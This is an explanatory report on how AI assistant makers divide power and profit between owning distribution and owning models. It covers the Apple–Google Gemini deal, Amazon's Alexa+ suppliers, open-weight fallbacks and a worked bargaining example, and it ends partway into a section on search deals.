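# Distribution versus Model Access in the Competition to Build AI Assistants

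## What assistants, models and platforms are, and what counts as a durable advantage

An AI assistant is a product that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or carries them out for one user. Examples are Apple's Siri, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Among the companies competing to supply assistants, Apple, Google, Samsung, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta already have phones, shops, office programs or social networks that people use every day, while OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the strongest AI systems but no phone business. An assistant needs both a route to its user and an AI system good enough to do the work, so most of these companies have to get one of the two from another company, often a competitor. Analysts and investors disagree about which side gains more from these deals, and for how long.

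### One request and the layers under it

Suppose a traveller says to a phone: "Rebook my flight and tell my sister."

The phone is the *device*. Its *operating system*, which is iOS on an iPhone and Android on most other phones, controls the microphone and determines which assistant opens when the traveller holds down a button. The *default* is the assistant that opens for someone who has never changed the settings. The operating system also controls permissions, and this request needs access to email for the booking, contacts for the sister's number, and a messaging app to send the news.

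The *assistant* is the product the user talks to. Older assistants mostly answered questions. An *agent* is an assistant that acts in other software, for example by booking, buying or sending messages. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) illustrates the difference with an email from a coworker. A chatbot helps draft the reply, while an agent can read the email, work out an answer and send it.

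The assistant runs on a *model*, the trained AI system that does the reasoning. People often confuse the two, partly because companies give them similar names (Meta's agent Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark). The assistant sends the model the request, some notes about the user and a list of the tools available. The model returns either a question for the user or an instruction, such as to search the inbox for a booking reference. The assistant carries out the instruction, sends back the result and gets the next step. Rebooking a flight can take many rounds of this. Because the model and the assistant are separate, a company can replace the model while the traveller goes on using the same assistant.

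Large models run in the *cloud*, meaning data centres whose computing power a company uses itself or rents out. Newer agents also have their own computer there. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse works on a "dedicated secure computer with its own browser", so it can keep comparing flights after the traveller has put the phone away. Every use of this computing power costs money. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*, reports that Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, checks a user's connected accounts only every few hours, and that these checks count against the user's quota even when the user has asked for nothing. An agent therefore gets more expensive to run as more people rely on it, unlike a calculator app, which costs its maker next to nothing however often people open it.

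The airline's site comes last and belongs to none of these companies. An agent can use an API, an interface the airline provides for other software, or open the ordinary website and click through it as a person would. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises the second method for sites with "no clean API or MCP" (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools). The airline may still block the agent. Messaging the sister requires another company's permission. If she uses WhatsApp, the message goes through Meta, which has its own agent to promote.

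So a traveller's seven-word request depends on perhaps five or six owners. *Labs* are the owners that train *frontier models*, meaning those at or near the best capability available at the time. A *platform company* owns a device operating system, store, cloud or network through which others reach users. Google is both a lab and a platform company.

*Distribution* is the means of putting an assistant in front of users and connecting it to their data and apps. Without that connection, the flight request fails at the first step. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that tie in with those companies' assistants, including Gmail, Maps, Outlook and LinkedIn. No start-up has a comparable list. However, Colville is arguing for intervention against the large platforms, and a count of products is weak evidence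 of how much each one helps.

*Model access* is the ability to use a model of a given quality, by owning, licensing or renting it. A *rented model* belongs to another company, which supplies it for a fee on terms that can change. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's continuing consent. This removes the risk that the terms will change, but whoever runs the model still has to pay for computing.

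### The personal agents of 2026

Companies have promised this kind of product for decades. Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, lists earlier attempts, from Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video to Microsoft's Clippy and Cortana, and blames their failure mainly on technology that worked in demonstrations but did little else. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that enthusiasts ran on their own computers, revived the idea. It was too awkward for most people, and the larger companies began building something easier to use.

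Google was early to release an agent for longer tasks, Gemini Spark. It first gave Spark to a limited group of users, then widened access in July. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) notes that subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria still had to wait. By October, Google was integrating Spark into the main Gemini chat, according to *Gemini 'Task' redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026).

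Grok Bot followed on August 11, as an early beta for paying subscribers. Its maker was Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which merged into his rocket company SpaceX and became SpaceXAI, and in October Musk renamed it SpaceXSI after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The company also owns Cursor, a popular programming tool.

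Two start-ups, Town and Instinct, attracted attention in Silicon Valley over the same summer. Town is mostly for work, while Instinct handles private errands such as groceries, unwanted subscriptions and restaurant bookings. Instinct uses a virtual phone and computer to load pages and apps much as a human assistant would (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*).

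Meta launched Muse on September 8, first in the United States. People can use it through its own app or WhatsApp. OpenAI responded three weeks later with dots, available inside ChatGPT. The Japanese launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), lists a cloud computer for each dot, connections to more than 4,000 apps, and contact by text message, Slack or Microsoft Teams as well as through ChatGPT. At first, only paying customers in some regions could use dots. OpenAI extended them to its Plus plan worldwide on December 2 (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

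In mid-October, Siegler (2026) was still unsure in *The AI Assistant Wars* whether Anthropic cared about consumers. Six days later, Anthropic announced Claude Duet, which reads email and calendars, drafts replies and follows up on unfinished tasks. This perhaps only partly answers Siegler's question, because Duet is a research preview with a waiting list and is aimed at professionals and small-business owners.

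Apple and Microsoft instead upgraded assistants they already had. Apple's Siri AI arrives automatically on nearly all Apple devices; Siegler judges it better than the old Siri but well short of Muse or dots. Microsoft added an agent, Autopilot, to its Copilot app. Amazon, which has the voice assistant Alexa, had drawn attention mainly for blocking other companies' agents.

### Who owns which layer

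The table gives the position in December 2026. "None" in the device column means no phone or computer system in wide use.

| Company | Device and operating system | Assistant or agent | Model behind it | Cloud | Other routes to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone, iOS, Mac | Siri AI | Draws on Google's Gemini, under an agreement | Own, for its own services | App Store |
| Google | Android, Pixel, ChromeOS | Gemini, with Spark | Own (Gemini) | Own, and rents it out | Search, Gmail, Chrome, YouTube |
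| Amazon | Echo speakers, Fire devices | Alexa | Own, and Anthropic's | Own, and rents it out (AWS) | Amazon's shop |
| Microsoft | Windows, Surface, Xbox | Copilot, with Autopilot | Mainly partners', above all OpenAI's | Own, and rents it out (Azure) | Microsoft 365, Teams, LinkedIn |
| Meta | Headsets and glasses, no phone | Muse | Own (Muse Spark) | Own, mainly for itself | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
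| Samsung | Galaxy phones, on Google's Android | Bixby, alongside Gemini | Largely Google's | Little | Phone sales |
| OpenAI | None | ChatGPT, with dots | Own (GPT) | Largely rented | ChatGPT's existing users |
| Anthropic | None | Claude, with Duet | Own (Claude) | Largely rented | Business customers |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | None | Grok, with Grok Bot | Own (Grok) | Own | The social network X, Cursor |
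| Instinct | None | Instinct | Probably other companies' | Rented | Text messages, by invitation |

Instinct's model entry is the least well supported. It relies on an aggregator's summary, ClawBeat's *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (2026), which reports that the start-up combines off-the-shelf models and adjusts them with some training of its own.

Google is the only company here that owns a phone operating system, a frontier model and a cloud business. Apple and Samsung have phones but rely on Google for the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have models but reach most people through other companies' devices. Meta and SpaceX are harder to classify because each has a model and a large social network, but their apps still run on Apple's and Google's phones. Instinct owns its assistant but little else.

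These positions change. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, from mid-2025, graded the same layers for five of the companies. It rated models "None" for both Apple and Microsoft, "Poor" for Amazon and "OK" for Meta, and it said Microsoft and Amazon might run short of access to leading models. Meta then spent heavily to catch up. Muse won good reviews before Meta had a true frontier model to power it, and by Siegler's account a stronger model, Wonder, went live in October. Stratechery also considered Amazon's partnership with Anthropic steadier than Microsoft's with OpenAI because Anthropic had no strong consumer product and could be content as a supplier, though Duet weakens that argument a little.

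### Head start, advantage and moat

Commentators use "moat" for almost anything a company does well. Three separate ideas are worth keeping apart.

A *head start* is the time a company has before a rival releases a similar product. Grok Bot, Muse, dots and Duet all work in the background while the user does something else, and all four appeared between August 11 and October 21. SpaceX had about four weeks to benefit from launching first before Meta arrived.

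An *advantage* is a difference that makes a product better, cheaper or easier to get today. On its *Claude Duet* page, Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, while OpenAI cited about 4,000 apps for dots at launch. Even if the two companies count the same way, which is doubtful, OpenAI can add connectors, and most app makers have reason to connect to both.

A *moat* is an advantage that keeps profits above the competitive level even after rivals respond. The competitive level is the return that is just enough to keep investors' money in the business. Higher profits attract imitators and price cuts, so one very profitable year is weak evidence of a moat if rivals have not yet had time to respond.

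Three tests help to tell a moat from the other two.

1. *Can rivals copy it?* For a model, copying means training another that is about as good. *Distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the job. A phone business is much slower to copy, because its strength lies in an *installed base*, the devices or accounts in active use. Microsoft had money, engineers and the dominant PC system, and it still failed to build a lasting phone business.

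2. *Can rivals go round it?* Nobody outside Apple can put an assistant behind the iPhone's Siri button without Apple's consent. Meta went round the button with an ordinary app, and a month after launch Muse was still the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Going round is easier where people *multi-home*, that is, use several competing services at once. It gets harder where there are *switching costs*, the money, time or data that a user or company loses by changing supplier. The detour may also be incomplete. Muse still comes through Apple's shop and runs under Apple's permissions, which leaves room for *foreclosure*: denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or worsening the terms on which they get it.

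3. *Does its owner keep the profit?* Something can be hard to copy and hard to avoid and still enrich somebody else. Imagine a phone maker with a billion loyal users and no model. If only one lab sells a model good enough for them, that lab can ask for much of what the assistant earns. If five labs sell equally good ones, they bid the price down towards the cost of computing, and the phone maker keeps more. The phones are a *complementary asset* to the model, something other than the invention itself that is needed to earn money from it, and the scarcer of the two tends to command the better price.

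A moat has to pass all three tests. The answers are matters of degree and can change within months, since a model that nobody could match in the spring may have several equals by the autumn.

Good evidence is also scarcest for the third test, because companies prefer to publish other figures. *Reach* is the number of people who could open an assistant, *use* is the number who do, and *profit* is what remains after costs. Muse shows how much these can differ. Meta can advertise it to the billions of people on its other apps. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up in about six weeks, and that roughly a quarter used it on a given day. That is around 2.5 million people, which is a quick success by most standards but a small fraction of Meta's audience. None of them pays for it. Zuckerberg plans to cover the cost by taking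 a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Until that cut is large enough, Meta has to absorb the added computing cost of each new user.

*Inget pris, inga intäkter* (Colliander, 2026) reported in September that Instinct had eager users but no revenue when investors were discussing a $10 billion valuation. That same month, Instinct was looking for more computing power to serve those users. Siri AI, by contrast, is on a great many devices whose owners may never use it.

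## How a company without the best model gets one, and what it risks

Siri AI reached those devices about two years after Apple first promised it. Apple announced a more personal Siri in June 2024 and postponed it a year later because the software did not meet the company's standards, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. Although Apple had phones, money and an AI research staff, it had to ask a competitor for help.

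A company without the best model can train a model, rent one, license a custom version, distil one from a stronger model, run an open-weight model, or spread its requests over several models. These options differ mainly in what the supplier can still change once people are using the assistant.

### The routes to a model

Training its own model gives a company the most control. It chooses the data, shapes the model's behaviour and decides when to update it, and no supplier can take the model away. But a good model is hard to make. Goldman (2026), in *Hey Alexa—Amazon may be teaming up with OpenAI*, recalls that research scientists who had worked on Alexa said in 2024 that Amazon lacked both the data and the specialised computers to train leading models. Two years later, Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, quotes Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI work,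 as saying its models "haven't been at the frontier". He hoped to close the gap within a year. Training also leaves a company dependent on whoever supplies the computing. Apple, for example, trained its newest models on Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

Renting a model from a lab is the quickest route. The buyer's software sends text to the lab's computers through an API and gets text back, and the buyer pays by the *token*, a unit of text about as long as a short word. The buyer controls its instructions to the model, the tools the model can use, the user data it sends and the rest of the product. The lab controls the model itself, and can raise the price, cap the number of requests, retire a version or tighten the rules on what the model will do. A company that has spent months fitting its instructions to one version may have to redo much of the work for the next.

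Some labs let customers *fine-tune* a rented model, which means training it further on their own examples. Owning part of the lab does not necessarily give a company more freedom to do this. Siegler's *Alexa+ Plus ChatGPT?* quotes a passage from The Information that describes Anthropic as stricter about fine-tuning than OpenAI. Amazon's staff could do no more fine-tuning than Anthropic's other customers, even though Amazon was the lab's largest shareholder, according to Siegler.

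Under a custom licence, the supplier adapts a model to the buyer's needs and may let the buyer run it in its own data centres. If the buyer does run it there, the supplier cannot suddenly change the buyer's copy, but it still decides what the next version will be like and whether to renew the contract. Custom work also takes up engineers' time, so a supplier may turn it down even when the customer is large and willing to pay.

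In distillation, the buyer sends many questions to the stronger model, the *teacher*, and trains a smaller model, the *student*, on the answers. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn from those steps too.

A buyer with full access to the teacher can train the student on more than written answers. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Suppose the teacher gives "gate" 60% and "terminal" 35%, and chooses "gate". A student trained only on the written answer never learns that "terminal" was also likely. With the probabilities, the buyer can train the student to match the teacher's whole distribution, usually by minimising −Σ p(w) log q(w), where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Full access also lets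 the student learn to imitate the teacher's internal computations. MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026), citing The Information, describes this as potentially more effective than copying answers.

A supplier can forbid distillation in its terms or hide the model's reasoning, but it has no technical control over a student model once it has been trained. When the teacher improves, however, the student becomes outdated, and the buyer needs the supplier's permission to distil again.

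The maker of an open-weight model can restrict only later versions, by keeping them closed or attaching a stricter licence. A company that adopts the model can retrain its copy, but it also takes on work that a lab would otherwise do, such as running the servers and preventing harmful answers.

Routing uses software to pick one of several models for each request. It can send a request to set a timer to a small, cheap model and a flight change to a strong one. The company that owns the router decides how much business each supplier gets, and it can move requests to another supplier without users noticing. A supplier can still change its model for the worse, but this affects only the requests sent to that model. But the company has to test every model on every kind of request, and models tend to fail in different places.

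### What Apple gets from Google

TechBriefly (2026) reports that Apple tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google. Quality may not have been the deciding factor, since Siegler mentions reports that Apple preferred Anthropic's models but found Google's business terms a better fit. OpenAI seems to have withdrawn by choice. The Financial Times described a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple so that OpenAI could concentrate on its own devices, while Siegler recalls OpenAI explaining that it did not want to do the custom work. If these accounts are right, Apple had three capable suppliers to consider, but perhaps only one would do the work at a price Apple would pay.

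Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on January 12, 2026. In a joint statement (Google, 2026), they said that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and that Apple had judged Google's technology the most capable foundation. They also said that Apple Intelligence, the brand name for Apple's AI features, would keep running on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple designed that system so that nobody, including Apple, can read or keep the user's data.

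The statement contains no price. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeats the outlet's late 2025 report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Later articles that give a figure mostly rely on that report, so they add little support for it. The Financial Times reported that the companies had structured the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. According to an unnamed source in TechBriefly's article, the deal is not exclusive, which would leave Apple free to add other suppliers.

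At that point, most observers expected Apple to run a version of Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple's Enhanced Siri Is Just Google Gemini in Disguise* cites Bloomberg's report of a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Apple's existing cloud model had 150 billion. Then in March, The Information's *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* reported that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to produce smaller models. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* remarks that Apple was paying to do what Chinese AI companies allegedly do in secret.

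Apple presented the results at its developers' conference on June 8. It describes a family of five models, the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM).

| Model | Main use | Size | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Everyday text and image tasks | 3 billion parameters | Apple devices |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Dictation, expressive voices | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time | The most capable Apple devices |
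| AFM 3 Cloud | General requests too hard for the device | Not given | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Making and editing pictures | Not given | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Using tools as an agent, complex reasoning | Not given | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia's chips in Google Cloud |

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, played down Google's part in Apple's new models. "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). He also said that Apple doesn't use Google's app code and that Siri doesn't get its knowledge from Google Search. Amar Subramanya, who leads AI at Apple, said the company had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier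 models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Refining a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. About the fifth model, Cloud Pro, Subramanya said only that its quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models.

Federighi's sentence would still be true if Apple used a version of Gemini that Google built for Apple alone, because that too would be a model that Google does not deploy to its customers. Apple writes that all its models "shared a common initial foundation" but does not say whose it was, and the January statement had promised models based on Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* goes further than Subramanya and describes the whole family, including Cloud Pro, as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. "Gemini in disguise" is probably the wrong description of the models on the phone, but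 nobody outside Apple and Google can tell whether it fits Cloud Pro.

Apple did a good deal of its own engineering. A large model usually has to fit entirely in a device's working memory, and 20 billion parameters are too many for a phone. Many large models contain groups of parameters called *experts* and choose among them for each token, but a phone cannot fetch new experts from storage that fast. Core Advanced keeps the full model in storage and chooses a set of experts once for the whole prompt, changing the selection only occasionally while it writes. Apple's researchers developed the underlying technique. Once such a model is on a phone, it needs no server, and Google has no technical means of switching it off.

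Cloud Pro leaves Apple more exposed because Apple moved part of Private Cloud Compute into another company's buildings for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company intends to keep requests private there. Apple controls all the software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. A permanent ledger records every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data, security systems from at least two independent suppliers must verify the software. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer.

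These measures stop Google from reading requests but do not oblige it to provide enough machines to answer them. The contract presumably covers that, but the companies disclosed neither the capacity commitments nor the financial terms (InfoQ, 2026). Apple's own servers keep running alongside Google's, which limits the damage if something goes wrong.

Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argues that Apple risks relying too heavily on a competitor and giving it leverage. That seems true of Cloud Pro but less true of the other four models. If the agreement ended, Apple could keep running those four on its own chips, assuming the contract allows it, though they would slowly fall behind without new Gemini outputs to learn from. Cloud Pro would probably handle requests such as rebooking a flight. Apple could move Cloud Pro to another cloud with Nvidia chips if it has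 the right to take the model along, but the companies have not said whether it does. Bloomberg reported before the January announcement that Apple wanted to return to models made entirely in-house and might have one with a trillion parameters ready in 2026, but in June Apple's most capable model still ran on Google's machines.

### How good Apple's models are

Apple's published evaluations show a large improvement over its earlier work. Its in-house graders compared two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one.

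| Test | Preferred the 2026 model | Preferred the earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Text, AFM 3 Core | 45.6% | 23.3% |
| Text, AFM 3 Cloud | 64.7% | 8.7% |
| Understanding images, AFM 3 Cloud | 37.8% | 9.6% |
| Dictation, AFM 3 Core Advanced | 44.7% | 17.6% |

The remaining prompts were presumably ties. Without them, AFM 3 Cloud won about 88% of the text comparisons against Apple's 2025 server model. When graders scored each answer on its own, overall satisfaction was about 36% higher than for the older model, and the score for following instructions was 21% higher.

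All these comparisons are with Apple's own products. They show that Siri's models improved a lot, but not whether they caught up with Gemini, GPT or Claude, because Apple published no figures against those models. Subramanya said Cloud Pro is similar to Gemini's frontier models but gave no numbers. Apple has been more open before. Its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) compared its models with open models of similar size.

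Without Google's machines, Apple would lose Cloud Pro, which beat AFM 3 Cloud by roughly 10% on overall satisfaction with text and 14% on images, and by 14% in mathematics. Apple could still answer ordinary questions on its own servers with a fairly modest loss in quality. But Apple gave no score for using tools as an agent, which is the main reason to have Cloud Pro, and the gap there could be much larger.

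### Alexa+ and its several suppliers

Amazon also ended up using a mix of models, though it began with its own. In September 2023 it showed a new Alexa running on its own language model. Former employees later told Goldman that this was only a demonstration and that the model was far from the state of the art. Amazon then brought in Anthropic, in which it had invested $8 billion. Alexa+, which it eventually released, runs on Anthropic's models and Amazon's own, called Nova. It became available to everyone in the United States in early February 2026.

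By then Amazon was already trying to use Claude less. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarises internal documents from late 2025 to early 2026 that Business Insider obtained. To save money, Amazon moved requests from Claude to its own models. It also stored answers for reuse and gave more fixed responses, so that fewer requests needed a model to reason from scratch.

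Amazon's own models only had to be good enough at the requests Amazon moved to them, not equal to Claude overall. The Information reported that Anthropic allowed Amazon's staff to distil its models. It is not known whether Amazon used that permission for Alexa, but if it did, Anthropic's models helped to train the models that replaced them.

In the same week that Alexa+ opened to all Americans, The Information reported that Amazon was talking to OpenAI about customised models for products including Alexa, with OpenAI assigning researchers and engineers to the work. The talks led to a deal on February 27. OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies would develop customised models for "Amazon's customer-facing applications", and Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. Chain Drug Review's *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership* reprints the passage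 on custom models, which says Amazon's teams can tailor OpenAI's models for customer-facing products and agents. The passage presents these models as an addition to Nova and does not mention Alexa.

The deal gave Amazon the option of putting OpenAI's models into Alexa+, but it does not show that Amazon has done so. The documents behind the Business Insider story are too early to settle the question. Siegler compares the $50 billion with the $1 billion a year that Apple reportedly pays Google, and half-jokes that everything has a price. The comparison makes Apple's deal look better than it is, because Amazon gets shares in OpenAI for its money, while Apple is paying a fee.

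It is also unclear how much a better model would help. One of Amazon's testers complained in October 2025 that Alexa had switched off a whole power strip instead of a light, stopping an aquarium filter and killing the fish. A stronger model might have understood the request better, but it would still have needed to know what was plugged into the strip.

### How a buyer can lose access

The best-known cut-off happened to Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI programming tool, which many customers used with Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to its models with less than a week's notice, while news outlets were reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. Windsurf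 looked for Claude capacity from other providers and promoted Gemini as a substitute. After the sale to OpenAI fell through, Cognition, another AI programming company, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access.

Windsurf was cut off because a competitor of its model supplier was expected to buy it, not because its product had changed. Makers of personal assistants are more exposed to this risk than Windsurf was, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell assistants themselves. Apple and Amazon are better placed because they have long contracts and far more to offer in return, so a lab would find it much harder to drop either of them in a week.

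The government can also stop a willing supplier from providing its models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A contract with Anthropic would have been little help during the 19 days its models were withdrawn. A company whose router could already send requests to another lab or to an older Claude model would have kept its assistant running, with some loss of quality.

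Labs also hold back their strongest models without being ordered to. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, on October 28, 2026, only selected users could get it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis ranked third. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A restaurant-booking assistant loses nothing by using Fable. Google's staged releases matter more to companies that rent its models while competing with Gemini, because they get Google's best model only when Google decides to offer it.

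### The open-weight fallback

How much a refusal hurts depends on what the buyer can use instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

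When open-weight models lag only slightly behind the best ones, a lab is limited in what it can charge for its model. If a phone maker could run an open-weight model for $300 million a year, including computers and staff, a lab with a model three months ahead could charge up to $300 million a year plus whatever those three months are worth to the phone maker. Above that price, the phone maker would do better with the open-weight model, so the lab can't charge for the whole value of having an assistant.

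Refusing to sell becomes a weaker threat for the same reason. In 2025, Windsurf's customers badly wanted Claude specifically. In December 2026, a company that lost access to every closed model could switch to open models and still offer roughly the quality of September. Few people would notice the difference in drafted emails or answers about their calendars.

Users might notice a small difference between models when the assistant works as an agent. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of such tasks, while one that does so 97% of the time finishes about 54%. Three months of progress could therefore matter a lot to a company selling an agent, but very little to one whose assistant mostly handles simple requests such as setting timers.

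Raschka's figures also compare open models only with closed ones that anybody can buy, so they leave out the stronger models that labs keep to themselves or offer to a few customers. A model may do better on benchmarks than in everyday use. Some American companies and government customers will not use a Chinese model, even on their own servers, so the relevant gap for them is six months. Amazon made that American model half a year after DeSantis admitted that his company was behind. A competitor may hesitate to rely on Amazon for the next version.

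## How the profit is divided between the model's supplier and the owner of the users

Open-weight models limit what a lab can charge, but the price could still be anywhere below that limit. *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) addresses a general version of this problem by asking why companies that invent something often earn little from it while their imitators and customers do well. It argues that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets needed to sell it.

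The British company EMI, for example, developed the CT scanner but lost its lead within a few years, eventually to General Electric. Hospitals needed training and servicing as well as the machine, and General Electric already sold and maintained medical equipment.

A companion article, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, builds the argument from three parts. One is the *appropriability regime*, which is how well the law and the nature of the technology protect an inventor from imitators. Labs can keep a closed model's parameters secret, but rivals can train a similar model within months.

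Another part of Teece's argument is the *dominant design*, the form of product that an industry eventually settles on. Companies compete over what the product should be until a design wins, and then compete more on price and scale, which makes factories and sales channels more important. Personal agents have no dominant design yet. Muse works through WhatsApp, dots through ChatGPT and Instinct through text messages, and nobody knows which one people will prefer in five years. If Teece's pattern holds, owning a phone system or a shop could become more valuable.

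The last part is how scarce the complementary assets are. A platform company gets most of the profit if several labs can supply a good enough model and users are hard to reach except through its platform. A lab gets most of the profit if its model is well ahead and hard to copy, and it has many routes to users. When both the best model and the best route are scarce, the two companies have to bargain, and the price depends on what each could do without the other.

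### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a platform company's assistant is worth $10 billion a year to it with the best model available and $4 billion with its own. Serving the assistant would cost the best model's supplier $0.5 billion a year.

Suppose that only one lab has such a model, and that the lab earns nothing from these users without a deal. With a deal, the two companies would together have $10 billion minus the $0.5 billion cost, or $9.5 billion. Without one, the platform would still have $4 billion, so the deal creates $5.5 billion. If they split that equally, each gains $2.75 billion. The platform would then pay the lab $3.25 billion, which covers the lab's $0.5 billion cost and its $2.75 billion share of the gain.

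The table repeats this calculation and then changes one thing at a time.

| $ billion a year | One supplier | A rival sells at cost | One supplier with its own app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the assistant with the best model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Minus the supplier's cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minus what the platform would have without this deal | 4 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Minus what the supplier would earn without this deal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
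| Gain from the deal | 5.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Half of the gain | 2.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| **Price** (cost + supplier's earnings without the deal + half of the gain) | **3.25** | **1** | **4.75** |
| What the platform keeps | 6.75 | 9 | 5.25 |

In the middle column, a second lab offers a model that would make the assistant worth $9 billion, at a price equal to its cost of $0.5 billion. The platform could accept that offer and keep $8.5 billion. The best model is as good as before, but it now adds only $1 billion to what the platform could get anyway, so its price falls from $3.25 billion to $1 billion.

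In the right-hand column there is no rival, but the lab has its own app. Without a deal, the app would earn it $3 billion a year. Supplying the platform would end that income, because people would get the same model free on their phones. The price therefore rises to $4.75 billion to make up for the loss.

All three prices come from one formula. Let V be the assistant's value with the best model, c the supplier's cost, f what the platform would have without the deal and o what the supplier would earn without it. If the two sides split the gain from the deal equally, the price is ½(V + c + o − f). This is the Nash bargaining solution, which economists often use for two sides equally able to wait. A company in a hurry will usually do worse. Apple, for instance, had already postponed its new Siri once when it negotiated with Google.

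According to the formula, every extra dollar the platform could earn without the deal takes 50 cents off the price. If the platform improved its own model enough to raise the value of an assistant built on it from $4 billion to $6 billion, the single supplier's price would drop from $3.25 billion to $2.25 billion. So it can make sense for a company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that it never releases. This may be partly why Apple keeps developing its own large models while it pays Google, although Apple would presumably also like to stop paying.

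The two changes can also occur together, so that the platform has a rival supplier and the best lab has its own app. A deal would give the two companies $9.5 billion between them. Without one, the platform gets $8.5 billion from the rival's model and the lab gets $3 billion from its app, for a total of $11.5 billion. No price suits both, so the platform uses the second-best model. The lab might earn less than $3 billion once the rival's model is on every phone, but anything over $1 billion is enough to rule out a deal. OpenAI's reported decision not to supply Apple and to concentrate on its own devices looks a lot like this case.

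Apple's negotiations also provide a rough check on the effect of competition. APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, which reposts a CNET article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says Apple would have paid Anthropic $1.5 billion a year. Apple reportedly liked Anthropic's models better. If that is right, and the two offers were otherwise similar, Apple did not think the better models were worth another $0.5 billion a year. Offers are rarely that similar, though, and Apple may have had other reasons to choose Google. The reported $1 billion matches the middle column of the table only by coincidence, because the example's numbers are invented.

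### Why Google pays for search and Apple pays for models

Apple and Google have a much older and larger deal in which Google pays Apple. Google has been the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser since 2002. It paid nothing for this at first, according to heise online's *For search in Safari*, but by May 2021 it was paying Apple more than $1 billion a month.

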